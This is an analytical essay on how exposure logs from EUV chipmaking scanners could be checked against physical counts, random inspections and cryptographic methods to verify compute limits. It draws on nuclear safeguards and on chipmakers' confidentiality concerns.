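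Governments may be harder to satisfy than chipmakers. In the dispute with Lutnick over a possible EUV scanner in China, ASML said it knew the location of every EUV tool it had ever built, according to Tom's Hardware. IO+ reports that ASML also noted that its most advanced systems weigh 180 tons, which makes secret transport implausible. ASML may well be right, but a senior official of a friendly government had not simply accepted its records as proof of where its machines were. Persuading a rival government to accept ASML's word on what the machines print would be harder still.

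China has particular reasons to doubt records signed by the scanner. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* relays a 2024 Bloomberg report that the two companies could shut down their machines if China invaded Taiwan. The Bangkok Post, which carried the same report, connects the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates EUV scanners need. Spokespeople for both companies declined to comment. A company that can stop a scanner through its software could presumably also change what the scanner signs, and Chinese officials might fear that the Dutch or US government would order ASML to do so. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denies that the company ever offered to act on a government's behalf, but even if true, this would not rule out a future legal order.

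China cannot buy EUV scanners, so it would mostly use ASML's signatures to check that factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States were keeping to an agreement. It would be unlikely to rely on those signatures. If China builds its own scanners, the United States might have to check records signed by a Chinese scanner maker, and it would be just as unlikely to rely on them. IO+ cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers.

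Every pass could require two signatures, one from the scanner's controller and one from a device that both sides had examined, so that neither side would have to trust the other's supplier alone. Shavit warns that a monitoring system for AI chips must withstand government hackers who may tamper with equipment before delivery, and the same would apply here. To guard against tampering, the two sides could order 40 identical signing devices for 20 scanners. Each side would choose 10 at random to take apart, and they would install the remaining 20 under joint supervision. If someone had secretly modified four of the 40, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the four was taken apart. These inspections would not catch a design flaw that both sides overlooked. The arrangement would also require ASML to let a device examined by Chinese engineers connect to its most closely guarded machines.

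## Checking the records against physical quantities

A digital signature makes later changes to a log entry detectable but doesn't show that the entry was true, so a verifier also needs evidence from outside the log. The verifier can compare the log with the silicon, photoresist and light used to print wafers, and with where the finished dies go. Nuclear inspectors have compared written accounts with physical quantities for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how large a discrepancy must be to be significant.

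### The nuclear material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its basic method resembles stocktaking in a shop. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 120 kilograms left. If the operator finds only 118, the MUF is 2 kilograms.

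If the measurements are accurate only to within about 3 kilograms, a gap of 2 kilograms could just be measurement error. Inspectors also need to know how much material would be a concern. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms.

According to the glossary, the MUF should be zero at a site that holds only countable items, and any other result needs an investigation. At a plant that processes powders or liquids in bulk, some difference is normal because no measurement is perfect. The expected uncertainty is 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant (which extracts plutonium from spent fuel), and 25% at a waste store.

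One per cent is a lot of plutonium at a large plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative uncertainty and A is the amount that passes through the plant between stocktakes. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645, because an alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above zero gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above that for the alarm to sound 95% of the time. For Japan's Rokkasho plant, with a 1% uncertainty and one stocktake a year, E is 246 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

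More frequent inventories would help, because less material passes through between them. But Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors can't do one every week. They have to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes.

### Discrepancies at Tokai and Thorp

In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, nearly 3% of the total. A few months later the government cut the figure to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error (The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). Lyman writes that of the other 147 kilograms, 106 had gone into liquid waste, 12 had stayed in the metal casings of the fuel and 29 had decayed into another element. He doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The IAEA said it remained confident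 that nobody had diverted any material (UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*).

At a nearby plant that made plutonium fuel, powder stuck to the equipment, and the MUF reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment before it could report in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

The accounts at Britain's Thorp plant showed a loss, but the staff were slow to believe it. A broken pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, into a closed cell. According to a US Department of Energy bulletin, the difference between what had arrived and what the plant could account for went slightly outside the normal range in July and August 2004, and safeguards staff were not concerned. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that the difference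 was 0.59% and the normal range was plus or minus 0.45%. In March 2005 the difference was 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but the staff suspected an error and kept the plant running. The difference reached 9% in mid-April, and the plant shut down a few days later.

Lyman was arguing that nuclear accounting is too weak, and chose cases that support this view. Those cases still suggest that an EUV scheme should set a deadline for explaining each discrepancy and specify what happens if the chipmaker misses it.

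### A balance for EUV passes

A chip factory ought to be easier to balance than a reprocessing plant, because wafers and masks are items with identifiers. No wafer sticks to the inside of a pipe. The factory's wafer account for a month would be

missing wafers = (in process at the start + started) − (shipped + scrapped) − in process at the end

The answer should be zero. A second equation, worked out here by analogy, compares the exposure log with any physical count that depends on the number of passes:

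Δ = Q / q − L

The verifier can compare the log with physical quantities by calculating Δ = Q/q − L. L is the number of passes in the log, Q is the total of something the verifier counts independently, such as litres of resist, and q is the amount one pass normally uses. If Δ is well above zero, the factory seems to have done more EUV work than it logged. For wafers, Q/q is replaced by the number of wafers of each product multiplied by its passes per wafer, added up across products, plus passes for rework and tests.

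The invented month had 540,000 passes in a country with one logic factory and one memory factory. Suppose the physical counts imply 2% more passes than the log contains, or 10,800 extra. At 14 passes per wafer, that would be enough for about 770 accelerator wafers. At 60 large dies per wafer, those wafers would hold about 46,000 dies, including defective ones.

The 2% gap is large relative to accelerator production. The country declared an output of 10,000 accelerator wafers, so 770 more would raise it by nearly 8%. Those 770 wafers would make up about 31 full lots, or one a day. Closing the balance separately for each factory would make the gap easier to notice, since 10,800 passes is 3.2% of the logic factory's 340,000.

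Under the IAEA's old formula, a verifier could reliably detect a 2% gap only if the uncertainty in its count was about 0.6% or less. But 2% may not be the right target, because no agreement has defined a significant quantity of accelerators. If the parties set that quantity at 100,000 single-die accelerators a year, the verifier would have to detect a gap of about 23,000 passes among the country's 6.5 million, or 0.36%. The uncertainty would then have to be about 0.1%, half of what the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant.

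### How good the physical counts would be

Nobody appears to have published error figures for these counts in an EUV factory, so the errors in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much such errors matter. The last column shows the result of applying the IAEA's formula to the invented month.

| Count | Quantity in the month | Assumed error | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
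| Wafers | 60,000 | None, if each has a serial number | One wafer |
| Mask blanks | About 460, at Samsung's 2026 rate | None, if each has a serial number | One blank |
| Light-source pulses | About 170 billion in the logic factory | 1% | 11,000 logic passes |
| Resist | 540 litres, at 1 millilitre per pass | 5% | 89,000 passes |
| Accelerator dies packaged | 420,000, at a 70% yield | 5% | 1,650 accelerator wafers |

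Wafers are the best starting point. Their makers could report sales to each factory, as blank suppliers could for masks, and an inspector could count carriers on the factory floor. The count is not conclusive, because factories also use many wafers to test equipment, and some of those never enter an EUV scanner. A chipmaker could also hide wafers by reporting good ones as broken, similar to the overstated removals that the IAEA lists among the ways to conceal a diversion. The factory should keep scrapped wafers, or their pieces, until an inspector has seen them.

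Mask blanks can also be counted, and a hidden accelerator design with 14 EUV layers would need at least 14 of them. But one mask can print thousands of wafers, so a count of blanks gives an upper limit on the number of masks and almost no information about how often the factory used them.

Pulses are easy to count, but the number per pass varies. The source makes one pulse per tin droplet, or 50,000 a second, so a 20-second pass takes 500,000 pulses if light reaches the wafer for half the time. The number rises with the dose and as the scanner's mirrors get dirty and reflect less light. The verifier could measure the pulses per pass on each scanner during a supervised trial and repeat the trial after maintenance. Comparing a scanner only with its own past records would miss a chipmaker that had under-reported from the first day.

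Resist is the least useful of these counts because factories flush their pipes, throw away expired bottles and use different amounts on different layers. A 5% error could hide enough passes to make more than 6,000 accelerator wafers. Resist purchases might still reveal that a factory is using EUV when it was supposed to have stopped altogether.

The packaging plant can count dies exactly, but the verifier needs the yield to convert that count into wafers. A chipmaker could also misreport the yield without falsifying any exposures. Suppose 75% of the accelerator dies work and the company reports 70%. It would have 30,000 undeclared working dies at the end of the invented month. The share of EUV use would still be correct, but the company could exceed a cap on finished accelerators without being detected. To prevent this, inspectors would need to count the rejected dies and test some of them.

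Errors in a pulse count partly cancel over a year if the count is sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low. If it is always 1% low, the errors add up, and the chipmaker could hide the same amount every month. The IAEA therefore sums the MUF over several periods, which can expose a series of small diversions that each look harmless.

### Checking items at random

Some false entries leave all the totals unchanged, so a verifier also has to examine individual items. As with the tiles of a mask, if a fraction f is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

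1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A check might consist of picking a pass from the log at random, finding the wafer exposed in that pass, and comparing its newest layer under a microscope with the registered pattern. If 2% of entries are false, 149 such checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

The total number of entries hardly matters when it is large. The same 149 checks would be enough for 540,000 passes or 5 million. The fraction of false entries matters much more. If 0.2% are false, the verifier needs about 1,500 checks. For a small collection, the formula overestimates the number of checks needed, because the inspector wouldn't check the same mask twice. If two masks out of 100 are false, 78 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

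The calculation assumes that the chipmaker can't predict or influence which entries are checked, and that checking a false entry always exposes it. If inspectors recognised a false entry only half the time, they would need 299 checks instead of 149.

The passes must also be chosen one by one, because a chipmaker would probably falsify whole lots at a time. Checking all 25 wafers in each of six lots would make 150 checks with much less walking, but if 2% of lots were false, there would be only an 11% chance that any of the six was false.

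Sampling entries from the log can't reveal exposures that were never recorded. Inspectors should therefore also choose wafers from the factory floor and look for their exposures in the log. Financial auditors similarly choose goods in a warehouse and look for them in the inventory records.

The verifier could spread the checks over several months if it were willing to accept slower detection. The IAEA's glossary mentions a 50% chance of detection as one possible setting for checks on fresh nuclear fuel. If 2% of entries were false, 35 checks a month would give about a 50% chance of finding a false entry in the first month, and the cumulative chance would pass 95% during the fifth. By the end of the fifth month, however, a chipmaker diverting 770 wafers a month could have made about 230,000 accelerator dies, including defective ones.

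### Which count exposes which false account

No single count would reveal every way of misreporting EUV use. The pairings below are inferred from the evidence each kind of false report would leave.

| False account | Most useful evidence | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered mask | Mask blanks | The supplier sold a blank that is missing from the register, the stockroom and the rejects |
| Wrong product label | Packaged dies and HBM | The packages don't suit the declared product |
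| Omitted exposure | Pulses and wafers | The scanner was busy, or a wafer has a layer that the log lacks |
| Undeclared scanner | ASML's shipping and service records | A machine or its spare parts are missing from the register |

The wafer account can sometimes reveal a false mask number. Suppose the factory prints 771 accelerator wafers and logs the passes under phone processor masks. The log would then show about 10,800 extra phone processor passes, enough for 540 wafers at 20 passes each. The factory would have 231 more wafers than the logged passes account for. The check works only because the two products need different numbers of passes. If both needed 20, the wafer account would balance, and the verifier would have to rely on random inspections and packaging records.

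The IAEA also warns that a country may borrow material from another site while inspectors are visiting. A chipmaker with several factories could move wafers or masks between them in the same way. Inspectors could count at all the sites on the same day, or read the serial numbers to make sure no wafer is counted at two sites.

### Advanced chips from older scanners

These checks cover only factories and scanners that the verifier knows about. Baker reports in a review of nuclear verification that inspections built around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The stronger system that followed, which has wider powers to investigate suspect sites and receives tips from national intelligence agencies, has had no known major failures.

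The largest known gap in EUV accounting is public knowledge. Chinese chipmakers make advanced chips on immersion scanners, the most capable kind of DUV machine, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei, was the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, according to *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026). SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

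Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that Chinese companies acquired close to 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone. Each could in theory make 2.4 million passes a year. About a dozen layers of a 7-nanometre chip need repeated exposures, and yields on SMIC's 5-nanometre process may be as low as 20%. Even so, Fedasiuk and Torres think China's fleet could almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants for 2026. That is nearly three times as many dies as the 2% gap in the invented country could yield in a year before defects, and printing them would involve no EUV passes.

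They also put China's current output at only 1% to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, so scanners are not China's only constraint. An account of EUV use would still cover most of the world's advanced chips, but it would be incomplete for China, the country of most concern to the United States.

China has also begun making its own immersion scanners. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reports plans for roughly five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers. The first five are 28-nanometre-class systems that chip factories are still validating, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). ASML makes about 130 immersion scanners a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

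The same kind of log could work for immersion scanners, which also use masks and factory software. The log would be much longer because these machines also print layers for ordinary chips. A verifier could narrow it to designs that use several masks for one fine layer, which is a good sign of an advanced process.

The MATCH Act, a US bill that would target the sale and servicing of immersion scanners in China, could affect how much outsiders know about these machines. The Dutch government has formally rejected it (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). In late November, when the bill had not become law, the government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's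 Chip Production* (2025) cites an expert who says that ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, and argues that ending this service would degrade the Chinese fleet within a year. Ending the service would also end regular visits by engineers who can see which machines are running and where.

### China's EUV prototype

A Chinese EUV scanner would be even less visible in the accounts, since it would have no ASML serial number, service record or signing key. Reuters reported a prototype in December 2025. According to James, it had made no chips by August 2026, and CNAS says it would not be commercially viable before 2030.

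In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate prototype of an EUV light source. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Commercial sources produce hundreds of watts. If a 500-watt source needs 10 seconds to expose a wafer, a 15-watt source with the same optics would need more than five minutes. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade and see the announcements partly as political signals.

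Forecasts like these could be wrong, but orders for mask blanks might give a verifier warning that doesn't depend on announcements. An EUV blank has little use without an EUV scanner, so regular orders to Hoya or AGC from a Chinese chipmaker would be a strong sign that it had a scanner. China could avoid these orders by making its own blanks, but that is another difficult technology to master.

### The suspicion that an ASML machine reached China

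The dispute over a possible ASML machine in China shows how accounting for the scanners themselves might work. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that ASML circulated a document in Washington after an April meeting with Lutnick. The document listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. According to the document, ASML could automatically detect when a machine lost its connection, and customers could not move a machine without ASML's help.

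US officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped specialised transport equipment and other components to China. They didn't provide documents or say they had proof that an EUV machine was operating there. ASML denied shipping any EUV-specific equipment. No public proof of an EUV machine in China appears to have emerged since.

Scanners can be counted individually, so their account should balance exactly. ASML's figures add up to 340 machines, 26 of them decommissioned. A verifier could compare this total with the number ASML had ever delivered, allowing for any in transit or storage, then visit the other 314 and check their serial numbers. The decommissioned machines would need particular attention, because someone could have rebuilt one or used its parts. The verifier would want to know who dismantled each machine and what happened to its mirrors and light source.

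One missing scanner would matter more than most errors in a log. By ASML's figures, a busy EUV scanner makes half a million passes a year. At 14 passes per wafer, that is enough for about 36,000 accelerator wafers, or 2.1 million dies before subtracting defective ones. This is almost four times the invented country's 2% gap over a full year. A smuggled scanner would probably make far fewer dies, because it would have to run without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

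## What chipmakers would want to keep secret

Checking an exposure log against wafers, masks and packaged dies gives outsiders information that chipmakers normally hide from competitors and even customers. A chipmaker that accepts the purpose of the accounting could still refuse to take part if it expected the data to reach a rival.

### What each record could give away

For each of the scheme's records, the table lists the secrets it could expose and a less revealing design. These pairings are inferred from how the industry competes.

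| Record | Secret | Who would want it | Design that reveals less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per design | Each customer's orders | Rival customers, investors | Delayed totals that combine several customers |
| First production use of a mask | Launch date of a new chip | Rival chip designers, investors | Publication only after the chip is on sale |
| Wafers exposed and working dies | Yield | Rival chipmakers, customers negotiating prices | Joint computation that gives only the discrepancy |
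| EUV masks and the lot's route | Number and order of EUV layers | Rival chipmakers | Inspection on site without copying |
| Dose | Sensitivity of the resist, scanner settings | Rival chipmakers, resist suppliers | Leaving dose out of the verifier's log |
| Rework flags | How well a process is running | Rival chipmakers, customers | Committed records opened only for random checks |
| Pattern files | Circuit layouts | Rival chip designers | Hashes, with small areas compared on site |

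Mask dates are sensitive because production starts months before a chip goes on sale. If a phone processor's masks go into regular use in March, a competitor can guess that the phone will appear in the autumn. Foundries would also want to keep yields secret, because a customer usually knows the yield of its own chip but not of anyone else's. At 60 dies per wafer, a yield of 70% gives 42 working dies and a yield of 85% gives 51. A customer getting 42 would have a good argument for a discount if it learned that another was getting 51.

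The layer order and the dose reveal more about how to make the chip. The trade press has published approximate EUV layer counts for several processes, but not which layers use EUV or how much light each one gets. A rival would need many test wafers to work that out. A verifier that counts passes doesn't need to know the dose.

### How two totals can reveal a secret

Published data can reveal the size of a customer's order even if customers' names are removed. In the invented month used earlier, the logic factory exposed 10,000 accelerator wafers with 14 EUV passes each. Suppose the verifier publishes the total of 140,000 passes, along with the 98,000 passes used for accelerators that were already in production the previous quarter. The difference is 42,000 passes, or 3,000 wafers, for new accelerators. If the trade press has reported that only one customer is launching a new accelerator,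 readers can work out that its first order was 3,000 wafers.

Yield is just as easy to recover:

yield = working dies / (wafers × dies per wafer)

The log lists 10,000 wafers, which hold 600,000 dies at 60 per wafer. If the packaging plants report receiving 420,000 accelerator dies, the yield is 70%, again assuming steady production. The verifier needs the yield for its own checks, so chipmakers can only aim to hide it from everyone else.

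A single total can sometimes reveal the size of a customer's order. If a customer ordered 6,000 of the 10,000 wafers and knows that the factory has only one other accelerator customer, it can work out that its rival ordered the other 4,000.

Statistical agencies have the same problem with business surveys, and they commonly withhold a total when fewer than three companies contribute to it or when one company dominates it. Rules like these would leave a verifier with little to publish. TSMC makes most advanced logic, so a world total for advanced logic would roughly reveal TSMC's own output. Only three companies make HBM, so any two of them could pool their numbers and subtract them from the total to get the third's.

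Rounding the published figures helps a little. If the verifier rounded to the nearest 20,000 passes, it would publish 140,000 and 100,000, and a reader could infer only that the new accelerator used between 20,000 and 60,000 passes, or about 1,400 to 4,300 wafers. That range is still useful to a competitor. Delaying publication by a year would probably help more, because order figures lose much of their value once the chip is on sale. The verifier could still receive exact figures promptly.

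### The 2021 US questionnaire

During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for some of this information through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). Companies had from late September until 8 November to reply. The department asked producers for annual sales by expected end use, and for details of the products with the largest backlogs, including the past month's sales and each product's top three customers with their shares. It also asked about inventory, spare capacity, expansion plans and how companies divided their output when demand exceeded supply. Respondents could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

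Replying was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel answers. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An individual investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

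Memory makers had more to lose than foundries from a leak about inventories and prices, because one memory design goes into many devices, according to a source quoted in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021). Buyers could use the figures to play one supplier off against another. An analyst added that giving the US government information about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks.

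In the end the companies replied but left out the most sensitive parts. TSMC included no customer-specific data, and Samsung said its contracts barred it from disclosing customer information, according to Bloomberg. SK Hynix said it had supplied data in a way that kept its clients' trust. Both Korean companies also minimised the sales and inventory data they submitted, according to Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). TSMC's reply reportedly included a forecast of $56.6 billion for its total sales that year (TechHQ's *Why the US demands sensitive data from world's top chipmakers*), from which little can be learned about any one product.

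The compromise that made this possible is encouraging for exposure accounting. ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* reports that Commerce agreed to accept figures for each customer industry instead of each customer. The Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor answered by describing its customers' industries without naming the customers. A product declaration needs much the same information, since it assigns a design to phones or data centres and can identify the customer by a code.

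The published findings were also fairly harmless, since they included no figures for individual companies. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, identifies the process generations in short supply, and gives medians. For example, buyers' median inventory of scarce chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to under five in 2021.

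But Commerce was looking for bottlenecks, so rough answers from most companies were enough. A verifier enforcing a cap would need complete figures and a way to check them. Industry totals also wouldn't have helped trace Sophgo's dies to Huawei, because that required the names of particular companies.

### What CHIPS Act applicants had to disclose

Two years later, the US government could offer money in return. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States, and applicants had to submit financial forecasts for their projects. *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (Jeong and Hwang, 2023) lists wafer numbers, operating rates, yields, prices and spending on materials among the required data. An executive at a Korean chipmaker told Jeong and Hwang that some of the requirements were hardly acceptable.

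The official documents were somewhat less demanding than that list. NIST's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023) describes a spreadsheet for an optional early application, with the number of wafers a plant expects to sell each month, the price in the first year and how quickly production will grow. Applicants could use their own format, and yield was only something they might discuss in an accompanying explanation. NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) goes further, suggesting that a revenue forecast could use capacity, utilisation, yield and price, broken down by customer, end market or wafer type. These figures were all forecasts, whereas an exposure log would show what the factory actually did.

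TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, called some of the conditions for US funding "unacceptable" in March 2023, but news reports differ on which ones. FTV News' *TSMC grapples with securing US funding while guarding trade secrets* (2023) connects the remark to the disclosure of prices and capacity. Gordon's *TSMC wants $15 billion in government aid for its U.S. chips plant* (2023) connects it mainly to a requirement to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The remark is therefore weak evidence of how strongly TSMC objected to disclosure.

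TSMC and Samsung both accepted CHIPS Act funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) puts Samsung's award at about $4.7 billion. SK Hynix had also secured funding by December 2024, according to TrendForce's *CHIPS Act Funding Highlights before Trump Takes Office* (2024). Outsiders can't tell how much information each company disclosed to get its award, because the law keeps the applications confidential. But the companies accepted the terms, which suggests that a large enough benefit, such as permission to buy scanners, could persuade them to join an accounting scheme.

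The legal protection for applicants' data is a useful model, but it has one large gap. According to NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information*, federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison, the public cannot obtain the data through freedom-of-information requests, and only staff who need the data can see them. However, the office that runs the programme may share the data with other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. A Korean or Taiwanese company might trust American officials not to pass its yields to Intel but still not want an intelligence agency to see those figures.

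Promises of confidentiality can also have exceptions. For a later survey of the chip industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to release data only in aggregate, unless senior officials decide that withholding it would harm national security. A government verifier would probably want a similar exception.

### Technology-protection laws in Taiwan and South Korea

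Even a willing chipmaker might need permission from its own government. In May 2022, Taiwan amended its National Security Act to punish anyone who steals, or copies without authorisation, trade secrets about "national core key technologies" for a foreign country. The penalty is 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* reports that the rules took effect after the government published a list of 22 such technologies. The list includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, which covers everything TSMC makes with EUV.

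The law also covers using, disclosing and concealing these secrets, according to the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li. An inspection that both TSMC and the government had authorised would probably be legal. But an inspector who copied a file outside the agreed limits and sent it to a foreign verifier might be committing a serious crime, so the limits would have to be very clear.

South Korea's law would be more likely to obstruct tracking, because it regulates deliberate transfers as well as theft. Under the text in CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), a company that developed a national core technology with government research money needs the industry minister's approval to export it. Other holders must report the export in advance, and the minister can stop it. Companies need approval to export technology in a separate category, called strategic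 technology, whether or not they received public money.

"Export" has a broad meaning here. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim's examples include giving technical materials to a foreign government for a licence or certification, and letting a foreign company view core technology stored in the cloud. A foreign verifier that read Samsung's recipes through a remote connection could therefore be receiving an export. A monthly count of EUV passes is probably not core technology, since no one could learn from it how to make anything, but the complete route of a wafer lot might well be.

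Using the Korean government as an intermediary would not avoid the problem. Article 9-2 of the same law bars state agencies from disclosing information about core technologies unless the disclosure is unlikely to harm national security or the economy. Even then, the agency must consult the interested parties, get the minister's consent and refer the case to a committee. An international agreement would need either a new Korean law or a standing approval for a fixed list of data. Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025), citing the Yonhap news agency, also describes a plan to raise the maximum fine for leaks from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won.

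### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

Taiwan has already used its law in a major case. In the summer of 2025, TSMC's internal monitoring detected unusual access to confidential files about its 2-nanometre process, and prosecutors announced three arrests in August (Taipei Times (2025)). Chen Li-ming, the central figure, had left TSMC for a marketing job at the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. He obtained the secrets from former colleagues to help Tokyo Electron win equipment orders for the process.

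On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison, according to Taipei Times (2026). The court also fined Tokyo Electron's unit NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, but suspended the fine for three years. Four other people received sentences of up to six years (Newsday). The ruling could be appealed.

The case is relevant to exposure accounting because the secrets went to a supplier, and the scheme would rely on suppliers of masks, scanners and blanks as witnesses. Having these companies send the verifier facts from their own records, such as serial numbers and service dates, would be safer than giving them anything from the factory's log. The case also shows that records of who opened which file can help catch a leak, so a verifier should keep such records on its own staff.

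### Checking records without copying them

The simplest protection is to keep the records in the factory. An inspector would read a route or design file on a screen there, with no phone or storage device, and leave with only an agreed form stating whether the declaration was correct. This should work for long files such as layouts, which nobody can memorise. It would protect short facts less well, because an inspector could easily remember that a process has 20 EUV layers and that the third wiring level is one of them.

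With committed records, the chipmaker could show the inspector less of its log. It would deposit a hash of the log, as described earlier, and reveal only the lines the inspector picked at random. In the invented month, that would be 149 of 540,000 lines, or 0.03% of the log.

Even a sample this small can reveal how much a customer orders. If each line includes the customer's name, a company with 20% of the passes would appear about 30 times in 149 lines, and the inspector could estimate its share to within about six percentage points. The chipmaker should therefore replace customers' names with codes that change every month. The inspector could still see the product type and compare the wafer with its registered mask.

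### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Secure joint computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three memory makers want to tell a verifier how many EUV passes they used for HBM in total, but not how many each used. Their figures, in thousands, are 50, 30 and 20. Each company splits its figure into three random-looking pieces and sends one to each of three computers run by different organisations. The computers keep only the last three digits of any sum.

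| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Last three digits of the row's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 417 | 902 | 731 | 050 |
| Maker B | 268 | 115 | 647 | 030 |
| Maker C | 584 | 391 | 045 | 020 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 269 | 408 | 423 | 100 |

Each computer adds the pieces it received and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 1,100, whose last three digits are 100, so the verifier learns that the total was 100,000 passes. Computer 1 received 417 from Maker A, but this could be a piece of any number. All three computers would have to cooperate to uncover Maker A's figure.

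The method keeps the inputs secret, but the result can still reveal information about them. Maker A knows that it contributed 50,000 passes, so it can work out from the total that the other two made 50,000 between them. It would be safer to reveal only whether the total is below the cap. Similarly, a foundry could enter the number of working dies it shipped, and the packaging plants could enter the number they received. The verifier would see only the difference, which should be close to zero and would not reveal the yield.

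Organisations have already used this kind of computation on real data. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade the right to grow sugar beet without revealing their individual bids. Employers in Boston have used it to measure pay gaps without handing over their payrolls. In Estonia, researchers used it to link about 10 million tax records with more than half a million education records. The invented country makes 6.5 million EUV passes a year, so data size should not be an obstacle. Nobody appears to have published a trial with a chipmaker's exposure logs.

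### Proving a total without showing the log

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend, and you want to prove that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. If the colours differ, you can always tell whether your friend swapped them. If they were the same, you would be right only half the time, so your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

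Modern versions replace the rounds of questions with a single short file that a computer can check. A chipmaker could use such a file to prove a statement like "the log behind this hash has 300,000 lines, every line refers to a registered mask, and no more than 120,000 lines refer to accelerators". The verifier would learn that the factory kept to its limit, but not which customers it served, how many layers their chips had or when production began.

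These proofs have been tested most thoroughly in cryptocurrencies. Zcash has used them since 2016 to check payments without revealing the amounts. By late 2025, developers could use clusters of graphics cards to prove that most Ethereum blocks, each with a couple of hundred transactions, were valid within the 12 seconds between blocks. Looking up masks and adding up passes is simpler than much of that work, and a chipmaker could spend days on each quarterly proof.

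Proofs about circuit layouts would be much harder. The pattern file for one advanced mask can be hundreds of gigabytes, and a program would have to decide whether the circuits in it amounted to an accelerator, which even human reviewers find difficult in some cases. On-site inspection is more realistic for layouts.

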